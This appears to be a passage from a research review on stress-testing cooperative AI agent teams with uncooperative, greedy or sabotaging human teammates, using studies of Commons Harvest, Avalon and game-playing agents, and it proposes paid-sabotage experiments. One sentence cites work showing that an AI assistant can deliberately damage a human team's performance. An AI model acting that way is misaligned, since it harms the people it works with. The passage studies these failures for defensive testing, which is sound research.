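Neither Sarkar and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues asked any participant to be uncooperative, so they could have observed such behaviour only if a participant happened to show it. If a share $p$ of people have some habit, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen participants has it is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Share of people with the habit | Chance among 25 participants | Chance among 50 | Chance among 73 | Expected number among 100,000 users |
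|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 99% | Over 99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 39% | 52% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 100 |

If one person in 1,000 behaves in a certain way, a study with 50 participants has about a 5 per cent chance of including such a person, yet a product with 100,000 users would have about 100 of them. The study would need about 3,000 participants for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At the $11 that Zhang and colleagues paid each person, that would cost $33,000 and include about three such people on average, too few to measure how the team copes with them.

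If none of 73 participants shows some habit, the researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 4 per cent of similar people have it. Among 100,000 users, that could still be about 4,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the participants resemble the users. People who choose to play a short game for money may be more attentive than warehouse workers at the end of a shift, and recruiting more such people would not correct this.

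Some lapses are common enough for a modest study to measure. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 240 people and 240 players controlled by GPT language models formed groups of 20 that chose between roads for 40 rounds. People ran out of time on 93 of 9,360 decisions, about 1 per cent, and six people dropped out for good (2.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 5 per cent). A tester could use these figures to set how often a simulated teammate stops responding, at least for online tasks of this length. A 25-person study would have about an even chance of including such a dropout, but only if the researchers kept unfinished games in the data.

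A public release reaches far more people. In April 2019, OpenAI opened its learned *Dota 2* team, OpenAI Five, to the public for four days, partly to see whether unusual play could defeat it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 3,193 human teams played 7,257 games against it, and that 29 of those teams won a total of 42 games. A random sample of 50 teams would have had only about a 37 per cent chance of including one that won. The learned team in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) won 627,280 public matches, or 97.7 per cent, and lost about 15,000, which gives its developers many more failures to examine.

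In both games, people played against the learned team, so the results don't show how the agents would cope with a human teammate. A public release is also a poor way to look for dangerous failures, because users suffer the consequences. Asking participants to produce rare teammate behaviour is more efficient than waiting for it to occur.

### Groups of people and groups of language models

Researchers have more often had a machine play the harmful role and studied how people respond. In December 2025, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest, the shared orchard in which a tree dies if someone takes its last apple. The orchard had six trees and at most 64 apples. Each participant saw only part of it and was told to collect as many apples as possible. In every game, a bot trained by reinforcement learning harvested without restraint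 throughout.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested both kinds of group with and without communication. People could send ten-second voice messages, and the language models could write messages of up to 50 words. Senders had to label each message as one of six types, such as information, a question or a proposal for a joint plan. Each scenario had one, two or three shocks to the orchard, all of one of the three sizes used in the 2024 experiments. Every group played all nine scenarios in order from mildest to most severe.

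Groups of people scored higher on the cooperative resilience index than groups of language models throughout, and communication helped the people only a little. Language-model groups that could not communicate did much worse as the shocks became larger and more frequent. Those that could communicate held up well in several of the intermediate scenarios, but their scores still fell sharply in the worst ones. The language models usually used up the whole orchard, whereas people tended to leave the last apple on a tree.

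Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then gave the human groups a harder version that lasted four times as long and had slower regrowth. They left out the language models because those groups had exhausted the orchard too early. People who could talk scored above 0.79 in every scenario. On average across the scenarios, the orchard held about a quarter of its maximum number of apples and 60 per cent of its trees.

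The gap between people and language models is probably real, since it appears in the surviving apples and trees as well as in the index, but its size is less certain. The main text doesn't state how many people took part, so readers can't judge how much the scores would vary with other participants. Every group also faced the worst shocks last, so the effect of severity can't be separated from the effect of practice. People's steady scores may mean that severe shocks hardly affected them, or that they were learning quickly enough to offset the damage.

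Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one language model in one agent design, though they think the weaknesses may be more general. They call for tests with other environments, larger populations and mixed groups. No group in the study combined people with language-model agents. The human groups did share the orchard with a learned bot, but that tests how people cope with a greedy machine. A team of learned agents could respond quite differently to a greedy person.

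*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) also put one bot in a group with three people. Each member decided how much of their money to contribute to a common fund. The bot always gave everything, matched the previous average or gave nothing, and the researchers labelled it as either a person or an AI. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, but the label did not. Because the researchers changed only one member's strategy and label, they could trace any difference to that member. A test of a learned team could use the same design with three trained agents and one person.

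Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, found that an AI assistant can also damage a human team's performance on purpose.

### People who work against a learned team

No controlled study appears to have told or paid people to free-ride in, or sabotage, a cooperative team trained by reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence comes from *Avalon*, a game in which sabotage is part of the rules. In the five-player version, three loyal players try to complete missions, and two spies, who know each other's identities, try to make the missions fail. A single secret vote from a spy can make a mission fail. The loyal players see how many members voted for failure but not which ones.

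*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, an agent that plays *Avalon*. It learned by playing against itself, without human data, and works out who the spies are from votes and failed missions. Serrino and colleagues let it play on a website for *Avalon* enthusiasts and collected 2,189 games that included both people and agents.

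In some of these games, a person played one of the two spies and DeepRole controlled everyone else. The three loyal agents won 42.2 per cent of 595 such games. When DeepRole also played that spy, they won 34.4 per cent of 3,000 games. Human spies therefore did less harm on average than DeepRole did, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. This suggests that a trained attacker can be a stricter test than a typical person, though the human spies may have done less harm because they cooperated less well with the other spy, which DeepRole controlled.

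The result is hard to apply to a warehouse team. DeepRole trained with spies in every game and knew that there were exactly two, whereas a QMIX or MAPPO team normally trains as if every member were loyal. *Avalon* also has no version without spies, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the sabotage hurt the team's performance. Since Serrino and colleagues gathered games from volunteers on a website, they couldn't control how much practice the human spies had against DeepRole.

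*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled study with 44 people, but the study did not include a team trained by reinforcement learning. In each game, two people played the saboteurs against one loyal person and three AI agents. The paper's new agents, called GRAIL, combine a language model with a separate calculation of who is likely to be lying. Teams with GRAIL won 67 per cent of 15 games, and teams with agents based on a standard reasoning model won 27 per cent of 15 other games (p = 0.054).

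GRAIL was less certain who the saboteurs were when they were people than when they were language models, and Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception. But all-GRAIL teams had won between 45 and 90 per cent of games depending on which of three kinds of language-model saboteur they faced, and GRAIL's win rate against people fell within that range. A tester who used only one of those kinds could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the danger from people.

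Skilled opponents can find weaknesses in learned agents when they have time to practise. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), two professional games testers looked for weaknesses in a pair of learned agents that played capture the flag. After six hours on one map, they could win consistently. They had studied the agents' favourite routes, drawn them on maps and agreed on ways to avoid them. A one-hour test might have missed this weakness. Similarly, a single agent in *VGC-Bench* (2025) won some *Pokémon* battles against an expert, but strong players could learn to beat it after enough games in a row.

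People also obstruct machines outside games. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Pedestrians who know that a cautious car will brake for them can stop it without a cone. Such cases show that deliberate obstruction happens and can be very easy, but estimating its rate also requires counting the trips that nobody obstructed. These vehicles also each drive alone. In a cooperative team, the tester would want to know whether the other robots take over the work of the one that a person has stopped.

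### Asking people to sabotage

Researchers could use human participants to repeat the comparison of idle, self-interested and malicious teammates. Each participant would fill one place in a team of trained agents. Some would earn money for every parcel the team delivers, some only for parcels that reach their own dock, and some for every parcel that fails to arrive. A fourth group would stay idle.

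If all the other team members are simulated, the sabotage harms nobody. If the team includes other people, their pay shouldn't depend on the result unless they have agreed to that risk. With real robots, someone could get hurt, so participants should first control a simulated worker.

Researchers also have to decide what to tell participants. Serrino and colleagues told everyone which players were agents. Rahimirad and colleagues, with approval from an ethics board, hid the presence of AI to avoid biased ratings, so people couldn't knowingly agree to play with machines. Hiding it may not have worked, since they report that GRAIL's repetitive messages made it easy to detect. Participants in the road-choice experiment knew that some players were AI, but not how many or which. A sabotage study could tell participants the same and explain the rest afterwards.

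Researchers can learn what people can do to a team by paying participants to sabotage it, but they need records of real use to estimate how often sabotage happens. A participant who wants to earn a bonus may try harder than a bored worker but give up sooner than someone with a grudge.

Such an experiment is harder to repeat than an attack by software because people remember what they learned in earlier attempts. Another pair of games testers might have needed two hours or twenty. Researchers should therefore publish the instructions, pay and practice time, and recruit new participants for each version of the team. They can replay recorded sabotage against a new version, but the recorded actions will stay the same even if the new team behaves differently.

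Regret also can't be measured directly in a test with people, because the tester would have to train a best response to each saboteur. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their agents for three billion steps, and a person playing five steps a second would need 19 years without a break to provide that many. The tester would instead have to train against an imitation of the saboteur, then check whether the response still works against the real person.
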